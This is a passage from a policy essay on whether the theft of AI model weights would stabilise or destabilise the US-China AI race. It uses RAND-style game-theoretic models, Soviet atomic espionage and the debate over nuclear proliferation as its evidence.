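Tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, give mixed evidence about escalation. In exercises described by MIRI, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI in secret, and both countries kept developing it, but more slowly. In another game, Intelligence Rising, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future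 of AI* (2025). The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. The exercises suggest that two rivals can tolerate considerable covert interference, and that fear of being left behind leads players to escalate. As in RAND's exercises, though, the players faced no real consequences.

### What coming second is worth

Outside a crisis, neither government has to decide whether to attack, but both have to decide how fast to go. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simple model of this choice for RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects precautions, and exactly one of them will reach AGI first. The outcome depends on four numbers:

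- *A*, the value of coming first
- *B*, the value of coming second and adopting the AGI that the other country developed
- *x*, a cautious country's chance of coming first against a racing one, which is below one half
- *c*, the cost to each country if either of them races, from misuse, loss of control or war

If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Racing alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 1 − *x*, so the expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). It also brings the cost *c*, which neither country would have had to bear if both had been cautious. Mutual caution is therefore stable if

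(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

If the gain is larger than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from, and both race. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, but mutual caution is better for everyone.

The harm that a race would cause deters a country only while its rival is cautious. Once the rival races, both countries will suffer that harm anyway, so each may as well improve its own chance of winning. Tan uses a similar idea to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment although they acknowledge that it could lead to global catastrophe. In Tan's model, faster development raises the risk of ruin for both countries.

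The model also shows how much trust restraint requires. A country does better to hold back only if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain from racing divided by *c*. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating a racing one, and the shared cost *c* is 2.5. The gain from racing is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so each country has to be more than 80% sure of the other's restraint.

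Abraham and colleagues do not discuss theft, but it could change several of these numbers. Coming second is worth more if the loser can steal the winner's weights, and caution is riskier for a leader if a racing rival can steal its work and overtake it.

| Effect of theft | Value of coming second | Cautious country's chance against a racing rival | Gain from racing | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
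| No theft | 2 | 25% | 2 | 80% |
| The loser can steal the result | 7 | 25% | 0.75 | 30% |
| A racing rival can steal and overtake | 2 | 10% | 3.2 | No amount is enough |
| Both | 7 | 10% | 1.2 | 48% |

With these numbers, theft makes restraint easier overall if both effects are present. The fear that a rival will overtake can at most double the gain from racing, because a cautious country's chance of winning cannot fall below zero. In this example, a theft that cuts the difference between first and second place by more than half will therefore always make restraint easier.

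The risk of a race is highest when a country expects its rival to steal its work on the way to AGI but doubts that anyone could steal the finished system. Both countries would race in this situation, which is plausible if developers use their best AI to improve security.

At the other extreme, the thief might do better than the developer because it avoids the cost of development. Abraham and colleagues mention this second-mover advantage as a possible extension of the model. If coming second were worth more than coming first, neither country would gain by racing, and each would prefer that the other pay for development.

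The model treats the two countries alike, although one may be much better at stealing. Suppose America expects China to copy its models but does not expect to copy China's. Coming second is still worth 2 to America, but coming first is worth only 7, because China would soon have the same system. The gain from racing falls to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and America needs to be only 50% sure that China will hold back, instead of 80%, to hold back itself. Even the victim of theft therefore has less reason to race, as long as theft does not also raise the victim's chance of losing.

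But discovering a theft could destroy the trust that restraint depends on. If America were 85% sure that China would hold back, it would hold back too. If a theft then convinced American officials that China was racing, and their confidence fell to 20%, America would race even though it would now need only 50% confidence to hold back. Officials who had expected the theft for years would presumably be less shocked, so theft that both sides take for granted should harm restraint less than a sudden discovery.

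### When AGI may be close

Countries do not choose a pace once and stick to it, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries earn a return from ordinary progress in AI. Let *C* be a country's return when both are cautious and *F* its return when it races alone. If each country commits to one pace, mutual caution is stable when

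((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (gain from racing − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Suppose the gain from racing is 3.2 and the shared cost is 2.5, as when a racing rival can steal model weights and overtake. In the one-round game, nothing would persuade these countries to hold back. In a repeated game they can hold back, but restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. With one-year rounds and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each, they will hold back if caution gives each of them at least 0.08 a year more than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 0.7, nine times as much.

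Theft affects both sides of this condition. A country that races ahead gains less from its temporary lead if its rival steals each new model, which lowers *F* and favours caution. But if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief may reach AGI sooner, which lowers *p* and favours racing. The first effect probably matters more while AGI is distant, and the second once it is near.

Countries that can react to each other can also sustain restraint by threatening to race permanently if they ever catch the other racing. If enough rounds are likely to remain, this works as long as both countries do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both race. Each country must also notice when the other cheats, which spies can help it do. The access that lets Chinese agents copy a model could also let them see whether American researchers have abandoned their precautions. If better security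 shut the spies out, the two governments would need inspections or some other form of verification.

### Sabotage as part of the race

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country can hurt its rival only by going faster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage as an option. In its model, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do.

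Root then adds repeated rounds, the chance of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. In the other RAND model, by contrast, repetition can help sustain restraint. But it helps only if both countries expect the contest to last. A government that fears a disarming weapon or an imminent attack has little reason to give up an advantage today for cooperation later.

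In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible when the dangers of misuse, loss of control and proliferation build up over time. Both countries may then want to keep the technology from spreading. Weight theft could add to these dangers, because every stolen copy gives criminals and smaller states another place to steal from. In the earlier example without theft, raising the shared harm from 2.5 to 4 would lower the trust needed for restraint from 80% to 50%. But both countries would suffer that greater harm if restraint failed.

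A shared interest in stopping proliferation would not necessarily prevent the United States and China from stealing each other's models. They could agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists while each still tried to copy the other's best one.

### Being able to survive a rival's lead

Two of the RAND researchers who criticized MAIM have since helped propose alternatives. The AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, is based on the view that the race is dangerous because countries expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whoever gets there first. This requires a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

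In Abraham and colleagues' terms, a country that could withstand a rival's lead would lose less by coming second. This resilience would reduce the gain from racing in the same way as theft does, but without depending on spies who may lose their access. It would also make a theft less alarming to the victim, which would already have prepared for a rival with equally good AI.

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, relies more on reassurance. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. America would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Gathering better intelligence also means more spying, which brings back the problem of telling an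 observer from a thief or a saboteur.

Supporters of MAIM object to hardening AI projects, which both plans call for. They want the projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation. If America buried its data centres, China might attack before the work was complete, believing that America was preparing a bid for dominance. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr would reply that an attack is less tempting when it is unlikely to succeed.

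Both sides could be right about different kinds of protection. China would have the strongest reason to strike a project that it could destroy but not copy. If it could copy the project but not destroy it, it would have little reason to attack and less to fear from waiting.

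## Atomic espionage and the end of the American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for weight theft is the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb's design. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb. The monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. The two countries did not go to war with each other, but they began an enormous arms race, so both sides of the argument about weight theft can find support in the case.

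### What the spies took

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting atoms of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and reactors make plutonium from the rest. A uranium-235 bomb can use a simple design in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium would start to react too early in that design. Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs, therefore developed implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. They tested an implosion bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki that August.

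Historians have identified four Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, compares what each could have known and concludes that Klaus Fuchs did by far the most damage. Fuchs was a senior physicist who attended meetings across the laboratory, understood the physics of implosion and had helped design a uranium enrichment plant. David Greenglass, a machinist, knew the shapes of the explosive charges. Oscar Seborer, a technician whom historians exposed only in 2019, probably knew the circuit that set off the detonators.

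The fourth spy, Theodore Hall, was a 19-year-old physicist. According to Associated Press' *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, a book about Hall argues that he was the first to reveal implosion, in a note that reached a Soviet officer in late 1944. A second source for the same design was useful because Soviet leaders worried that the Americans were feeding them false information.

That worry had already delayed them. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet project, describes the delay in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In October 1941, a spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the German army was closing in on Moscow, so nobody acted on the report. As late as May 1945, Beria and Igor Kurchatov,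 the project's scientific director, were asking for only another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Despite years of excellent intelligence, Stalin did not order a crash programme until two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown publicly that the weapon worked.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the spies. He presented stolen findings as promising ideas and became known for his scientific intuition.

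### Why uranium took longer than the design

*Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) reports Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying saved it two or three years. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, puts the saving at a year or two. The historian Michael Gordin argues that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that it may have saved them little time, though it did spare them a great deal of uncertainty. These are all informed guesses, and even three years is short compared with the decades the Cold War lasted.

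The Soviets had a good description of the American bomb in 1945 but could not test a copy until 1949, partly because they had hardly any uranium. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get it, whereas the Americans had a supply from the Belgian Congo. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large uranium deposits in their occupation zone in Germany.

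By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. About half of them mined or prospected for uranium, some 200,000 in Eastern Europe and over 100,000 in the Soviet Union. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Most of the rest worked in construction.

Problems with the first plutonium-producing reactor closed it for a year, adding to the delay caused by uranium. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, notes that the test came 20 months after the target date the Soviet government had set in 1946. Both causes of delay were problems of making the material, which a drawing of the bomb could not solve.

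The stolen design helped because it used plutonium, which the Soviets could make before highly enriched uranium. They produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so they could not have built the simpler gun-type bomb in 1949. Without the spies, they would have had to work out implosion themselves or wait for the enriched uranium, which fits Holloway's estimate of a first bomb in 1951 or 1952.

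The shortage of material also limited the first bomb's value. The Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December, a rate of about six bombs a year. These dates, from a Soviet committee's records, seem to conflict with Bas and Coe's claim that the Soviets delayed their test until they had material for more bombs.

### Hall's argument against a monopoly

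Hall never admitted to a specific act of spying, but in a statement for the book he wrote that in 1944 he "was worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. His wife, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, said he had watched fascism grow out of economic depression in Europe and feared that a reactionary America with the only atomic bombs would dictate to everyone else.

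This is an early form of the argument that theft stabilizes competition by limiting how far ahead any one power can get. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also thought the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. According to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), David Lindorff goes further in a recent book and credits Hall and Fuchs with making mutual assured destruction possible. Hall may have been less even-handed in 1944 than his later statements suggest. Notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took from Soviet files record Hall saying that year that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon.

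Hall worried about what the United States would do with its nuclear monopoly, but people who now think weight theft is stabilizing worry at least as much about what a frightened country that is behind in AI would do to prevent a rival's monopoly.

American behaviour between 1945 and 1949 gives Hall's fear limited support. Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. He came closest in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although they could not carry atomic bombs. Holloway thinks the monopoly made the Americans more confident and more willing to promise to defend Western Europe. It made Stalin more cautious about war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he thought any concession would invite more pressure.

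Fuchs's spying may have encouraged Stalin's stubbornness in bargaining. According to Carnegie Quarterly, it let Soviet leaders know that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, far too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. A government that steals its rival's secrets may learn that it has less to fear.

The timing weakens Lindorff's larger claim. The Soviets would probably have had a bomb by 1952 anyway, so any war that Hall and Fuchs prevented must be one that America would otherwise have started in the two or three years their spying saved the Soviets. The obvious candidate is an atomic attack on Chinese or North Korean forces during the Korean War. But Holloway gives several reasons other than the Soviet bomb for Truman's decision not to use atomic weapons there: Korea had few good targets, attacks on China would have widened the war, and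 America's allies were strongly opposed. Fear of Soviet retaliation may have added to the worry about a wider war, but Truman had strong reasons to refuse without it.

### Why America did not attack first

Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its advantage while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds similar ideas throughout the American armed forces. In December 1947, a board evaluating atomic tests in the Pacific reported that attack was the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons, and that America must be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider such a policy and marked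 the relevant paragraphs for him.

The best-known proposals for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. On 25 August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience in Boston that America should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel ...". According to *What Are We Waiting For*, an account of the controversy, Matthews compared this to the American Revolution, whose patriots had started a war for a holy cause. Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

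These proposals still made some strategic sense in 1950, because the Soviets had tested a bomb but did not yet have an arsenal. According to Burr, they could deliver only a few bombs at the end of 1951 and did not begin large-scale production until 1953. For up to four years, the United States thus knew that its advantage was shrinking and could still have attacked at relatively low risk to its own cities, but it did not. This restraint is the best evidence from this case that a leading power can lose a monopoly to theft without starting a war.

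But the theft did little to keep the peace. American planners did not believe that the bomb would win a war quickly. In May 1949, a military study concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might strengthen its people's will to fight. The war plan the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe and that the Allies would have to fight their way back, as they had in 1944–45.

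The American monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage. A preventive war would have brought heavy losses, and preventive-war models predict peace when the expected losses are large enough, however fast the balance of power is shifting. American leaders were also reluctant to strike first, and until September 1949 they thought the monopoly would last for years. If a lead in AI were decisive, the state that held it would have a stronger reason to defend it than Truman had to defend the nuclear monopoly.

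### What Washington expected

American intelligence tried repeatedly to forecast the first Soviet bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the forecasts up to the week of the test, and Burr adds one made three weeks after it.

| Date of forecast | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
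| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 |
| 24 August 1949, five days before the test | No change |
| 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test | No change |

As analysts studied the question, their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. Their main mistake was to assume that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet Union. They knew that the country had no high-grade ore, that Britain and America were buying up foreign supplies, and that export controls covered uranium-processing equipment. But they were unaware of usable deposits in the Urals.

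Analysts also had evidence that pointed the other way. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year, and metal this pure had no plausible use except to extract uranium from ore. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts noticed that this was far more than the known Soviet reserves could support, but they still trusted the reserve figures.

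Steury notes that the CIA's analysts also believed, until at least 1950, that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. After the Soviet test, a senator asked the CIA's director how the Soviets could have found the best method without assistance. The director responded by praising Soviet science. Police arrested Fuchs a few months later.

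The case is a poor test of the claim that *expected* theft is stabilizing, because Washington neither expected nor knew about the theft and so could not adjust its plans to it. It expected the Soviets to build a bomb on their own, several years later than they did.

Only Moscow knew about the theft, and this knowledge could have made it more patient. But the Soviet Union had other reasons for restraint. It had just lost 26 or 27 million people, and Stalin thought the next great war was 20 or 30 years away, partly because the Americans were demobilizing. There is no evidence in the record that the stolen design in particular was the reason the Soviets held back.

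The events of 1949 are a better example of a long monopoly that ends in one unpleasant surprise. Models of preventive war suggest that this pattern is the most likely to provoke the leader, though in 1949 the United States responded by building up its arms rather than attacking.

### The American response

On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Burr explains that the Soviets had hoped to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own weapons programme.

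The arms race sped up anyway. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that America would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a much more powerful reaction. The first full test, in November 1952, released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, more than 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

The announcement had a similar effect in Moscow. Soviet scientists had recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the atomic test and did not act on the recommendation. As soon as he learned of Truman's decision, he asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. The Soviets tested an intermediate design in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Both governments had already been exploring the weapon, so the surprise of 1949 probably sped up its development rather than started it.

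Truman also asked for a review of American strategy. The resulting paper, NSC 68, warned in April 1950 that the Soviets would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and called for a rapid build-up of all the armed forces. Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the drafting, thought the risk of war was considerably greater than it had been the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in *America's Cold Warrior*. The Soviet bomb and the communist victory in China had both alarmed officials.

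American fears far exceeded Soviet strength. In October 1949, the US Air Force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, although the Soviets did not yet have the plutonium for a second bomb. The theft of an AI model could provoke similarly exaggerated fears if the victim reacted to the theft itself rather than to what the thief could so far do with the model.

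The American stockpile grew enormously over the following decade. The figures for the 1940s come from Carnegie Quarterly, and the later ones are rough numbers from Holloway's interview.

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 56 |
| 1953 | About 1,000 |
| 1957 | About 5,000 |
| 1960 | About 20,000 |

The Soviet test was not the only cause of this buildup. The stockpile had already grown sixfold in the two years to 1948, as relations worsened and talks on international control of atomic energy failed. It grew about 18-fold in the next five years. That was a slower yearly rate, but it added about a thousand bombs, which mattered far more than the 47 added in the earlier period. Without the spies, the Soviets would still have tested a bomb by about 1952, and the Americans would presumably have reacted then. The theft brought the American reaction forward,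 but nobody can say whether it made the arms race any larger in the end.

It is even harder to say how much the stolen bomb contributed to the tripling of the defence budget between 1950 and 1953. Holloway says that NSC 68's proposals seemed unrealistic when Truman received them and gained force only when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The bomb's contribution to rearmament therefore depends on whether it helped to start the Korean War.

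### The bomb and the Korean War

Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, needed Stalin's approval to invade South Korea. Burr says that having the bomb "emboldened" Stalin to approve the invasion, and cites Evgueni Bajanov's judgment that Stalin had become more confident of the communist bloc's strength. If so, the theft contributed to the Korean War, which began within a year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

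Holloway disagrees, and the dates support his view. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told Kim not to attack. Stalin did not change his mind until January 1950. When Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin explained that the Chinese communists, having won their civil war, could now pay more attention to Korea. Stalin also knew how few bombs he had. Bajanov's phrase also fits an explanation based on China, since the communist victory there had strengthened the bloc at least as much as a handful of bombs had.

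The Soviet bomb may have mattered more to China. When UN forces advanced into North Korea later in 1950, some Chinese leaders feared that entering the war would lead to an American atomic attack. Those who favoured entering answered that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the bomb, would deter such an attack. Without espionage, the Soviets would probably not yet have tested a bomb, and this argument would have been weaker. China might have intervened anyway, but the case suggests that a state that steals a weapon can embolden its allies even if it becomes little bolder itself.

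### Uranium and chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these comparisons object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz replies that a comparison can also help show where an old policy would fail.

| | Soviet atomic espionage | Weight theft |
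|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | Instructions for making a bomb | A finished model, without the instructions |
| What the thief still needs | Uranium, reactors and factories | Chips |
| Delay before use | About four years | Probably weeks or months |
| How long the prize stays valuable | Many years | Until newer models overtake it |
| How the victim might find out | Radioactive dust from a test | Possibly never |

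Fuchs and Hall stole know-how. The nearest equivalent in AI is stealing the methods for training a model, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. Stealing weights is more like stealing a working bomb that the thief can duplicate in any suitable factory. The atomic case therefore probably understates how fast stolen weights could change the balance. It may also understate how quickly the change would fade, because a bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, while a four-year-old AI model is of little use in competing with the latest ones.

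When a technology is still developing, stolen research cannot supply the breakthroughs that come later, as the hydrogen bomb shows. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets the American ideas of two years earlier, but Los Alamos did not yet have a working design. Sakharov's group, which did not see this intelligence, devised the bomb that the Soviets tested in 1953.

A shortage of chips, like a shortage of uranium, can hold back a country that already has the secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track and control chips much as they once did uranium. To deny uranium to the Soviets, American officials removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from what was to be the Soviet zone of Germany and had a German plant that made uranium metal bombed. By December 1945 they claimed to control 90% of the world's supplies of uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. These measures were not enough,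 because there was more uranium in the ground than the Americans thought and Stalin could order hundreds of thousands of people to dig for it.

Uranium can be mined, but making advanced chips takes machinery and skills that China has struggled for years to master, so controls on chips may last longer than controls on uranium did. On the other hand, the Soviets began with hardly any uranium, while China already has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and could use a stolen model immediately. China could also run later stolen models on the same chips, whereas each new Soviet bomb needed more plutonium.

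Because American analysts trusted the uranium controls, they dismissed good evidence that the controls were failing. An American government that trusted its chip controls to keep China behind could make the same mistake about smuggled chips, foreign data centres or a Chinese advance in manufacturing.

Toby Ord, whose work Hatz discusses, draws a different lesson from the Soviet spies. He argues that if even security like that at Los Alamos could not stop the main ideas from leaking, rivals will stay close behind whoever first develops powerful AI. Developers should therefore not leave safety research until just before they reach powerful AI, when they will have little time for it. This advice follows from the safety-margin argument, and it holds whether or not theft also discourages war.

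Detection may be the most important difference between atomic espionage and the theft of model weights. An atomic test leaves dust that any country with suitable aircraft can collect, and the Americans needed only a few weeks to establish that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb. Truman could then announce it publicly, so both governments knew that the American monopoly was over. Running a stolen model leaves no such trace. The American reaction in 1949–50 is therefore a guide to what might follow if a theft of weights became known, but most thefts may never become known.

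## Whether the spread of nuclear weapons made states safer, and what carries over to AI

The Soviet Union was the second country to build an atomic bomb, and seven more have nuclear weapons today. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union built its first. Political scientists disagree about whether the spread of these weapons helped prevent their use. Their disagreement matters here because the theft of model weights would also spread a powerful technology to a rival.

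### Why more nuclear states might be better

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons is better than either no spread or a rapid one. He thought leaders start wars when they expect the losses to be limited. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they believed their forces were about equal. A leader who attacks a nuclear-armed country cannot expect limited losses, and can see this without carefully comparing forces. Losing one or two cities would outweigh almost anything a war could gain.

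Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack. Suppose the attacker would gain 1 unit of value from conquest and lose 200 from retaliation. The attack is no longer worthwhile if the chance of retaliation exceeds 0.5%.

Waltz therefore thought that small, crude arsenals would be enough to deter an attack. To disarm a country, an attacker has to know how many warheads the country has and where they all are, and be sure that none will be moved or fired first. In 1962 American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but they would not guarantee the rest. A poor country could deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let its rivals suspect that it had more.

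A country whose weapons can survive an attack also doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal. "More is not better if less is enough," Waltz wrote, and he expected new nuclear states to spend less on arms than before.

Waltz's argument depends on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, and he did not recommend giving them to more states. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, or one every five years, and thought this pace gave governments time to learn what the weapons could and could not do for them.

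### Why organizations might fail

Waltz assumed that states would take good care of their nuclear weapons because they have every reason to. Scott Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, objected that military organizations look after the weapons, and that their interests may differ from their country's. Armed forces follow routines, compete for money and tend to correct a bad practice only after it has failed.

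Sagan expects officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do, because officers are more likely to think that war is coming anyway, they like plans that give them the initiative, and they are not responsible for running a defeated country. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, warned that waiting until the Soviets could destroy the United States was a "suicidal path". President Eisenhower rejected preventive war, partly because he did not know what America would do with a ruined Soviet Union. In 1954 he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?"

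Firm civilian control does not remove the problem. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, describes Brasstacks, an Indian military exercise of 1986–87 that involved about 250,000 troops and alarmed Pakistan. General Krishnaswami Sundarji, the Indian army chief, had hoped to provoke Pakistan into a response that would justify destroying its nuclear programme, according to one of his senior associates. The general who commanded India's western army later wrote that the prime minister had not known of Sundarji's plan. Many accounts nevertheless treat the crisis that followed the exercise as a misunderstanding.

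Armed forces may also leave their nuclear weapons exposed to attack. In the 1950s, American admirals resisted building missile submarines because they preferred submarines that hunted ships. Missile submarines later became the hardest American nuclear weapons to destroy. Pakistani engineers gave away a secret missile site by building roads with the wide curves that long missiles need, a mistake Soviet engineers had made decades earlier.

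Sagan expects serious accidents in any system that is both complicated and fast, because nobody can foresee every combination of faults and there is little time to intervene. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a California base, then launched the tenth on a previously scheduled test flight. Nobody had considered how the launch might look to Moscow. Two days later, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a technician had loaded a training tape into the live system.

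None of these episodes led to a nuclear war, so Waltz's supporters can cite the same history. But Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post, calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Surviving the Cold War is weak evidence that the risk was small, because even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one.

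### Counting wars between nuclear states

Statistical studies compare pairs of states according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war are much lower when both states have them and higher when only one does. Militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, are also more likely when only one state has them. If AI had the same effect, a theft that ended one state's monopoly would make war less likely.

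Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the evidence with methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference for wars or smaller conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars, apparently because states expand their interests after they get nuclear weapons.

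An estimate as large as 2.7 million usually means the event hardly ever happened in one of the groups, so the data barely limit how large the effect could be. Pairs of nuclear states are also scarce. The eight nuclear states of 1999 made only 28 pairs, and many of these, such as Britain and France, had no reason to fight. Suppose pairs of nuclear states would normally fight once every 1,000 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair observed for one year). A study covering 500 pair-years would then have a 61% chance of including no wars, even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

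Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries that expect conflict are the most likely to want nuclear weapons. *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (Gartzke and Jo 2009) addresses this with instruments, factors that influence whether a state builds nuclear weapons but should not otherwise affect its disputes. It finds that the weapons raise a state's diplomatic status but have little effect on whether it fights.

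Later work has not settled the matter. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis, criticizes Bell and Miller for including every pair of states without properly accounting for the differences among them. Most pairs would be unlikely to fight whatever weapons they had. When those differences are handled in other ways, the evidence for deterrence holds up better than the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) find significantly more indirect conflict, in which rivals avoid fighting each other directly, between nuclear states. They think earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked this kind of conflict.

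These results are too fragile to show that spreading a powerful technology makes rivals safer. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins warns that nuclear crises are so rare that researchers can infer very little from them. Higgins tentatively finds that an arsenal that can survive an attack helps a state prevail in a crisis more than a larger arsenal does.

### Kargil and the stability-instability paradox

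There are so few cases that one conflict can change the conclusion. In May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, India discovered Pakistani troops in the mountains near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. More than 1,000 soldiers died in about two months of fighting, which is enough to count as a war under the common research threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

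Sagan explains Kargil partly by the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to start a small conventional one. Pakistani officers seem to have reasoned this way, since they insisted at the height of the fighting that there was no chance of a full-scale war. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif was less sure, and agreed to withdraw after flying to Washington in July. India had been preparing tanks and artillery for a counter-offensive, and its prime minister had warned the Americans that he might order attacks into Pakistan.

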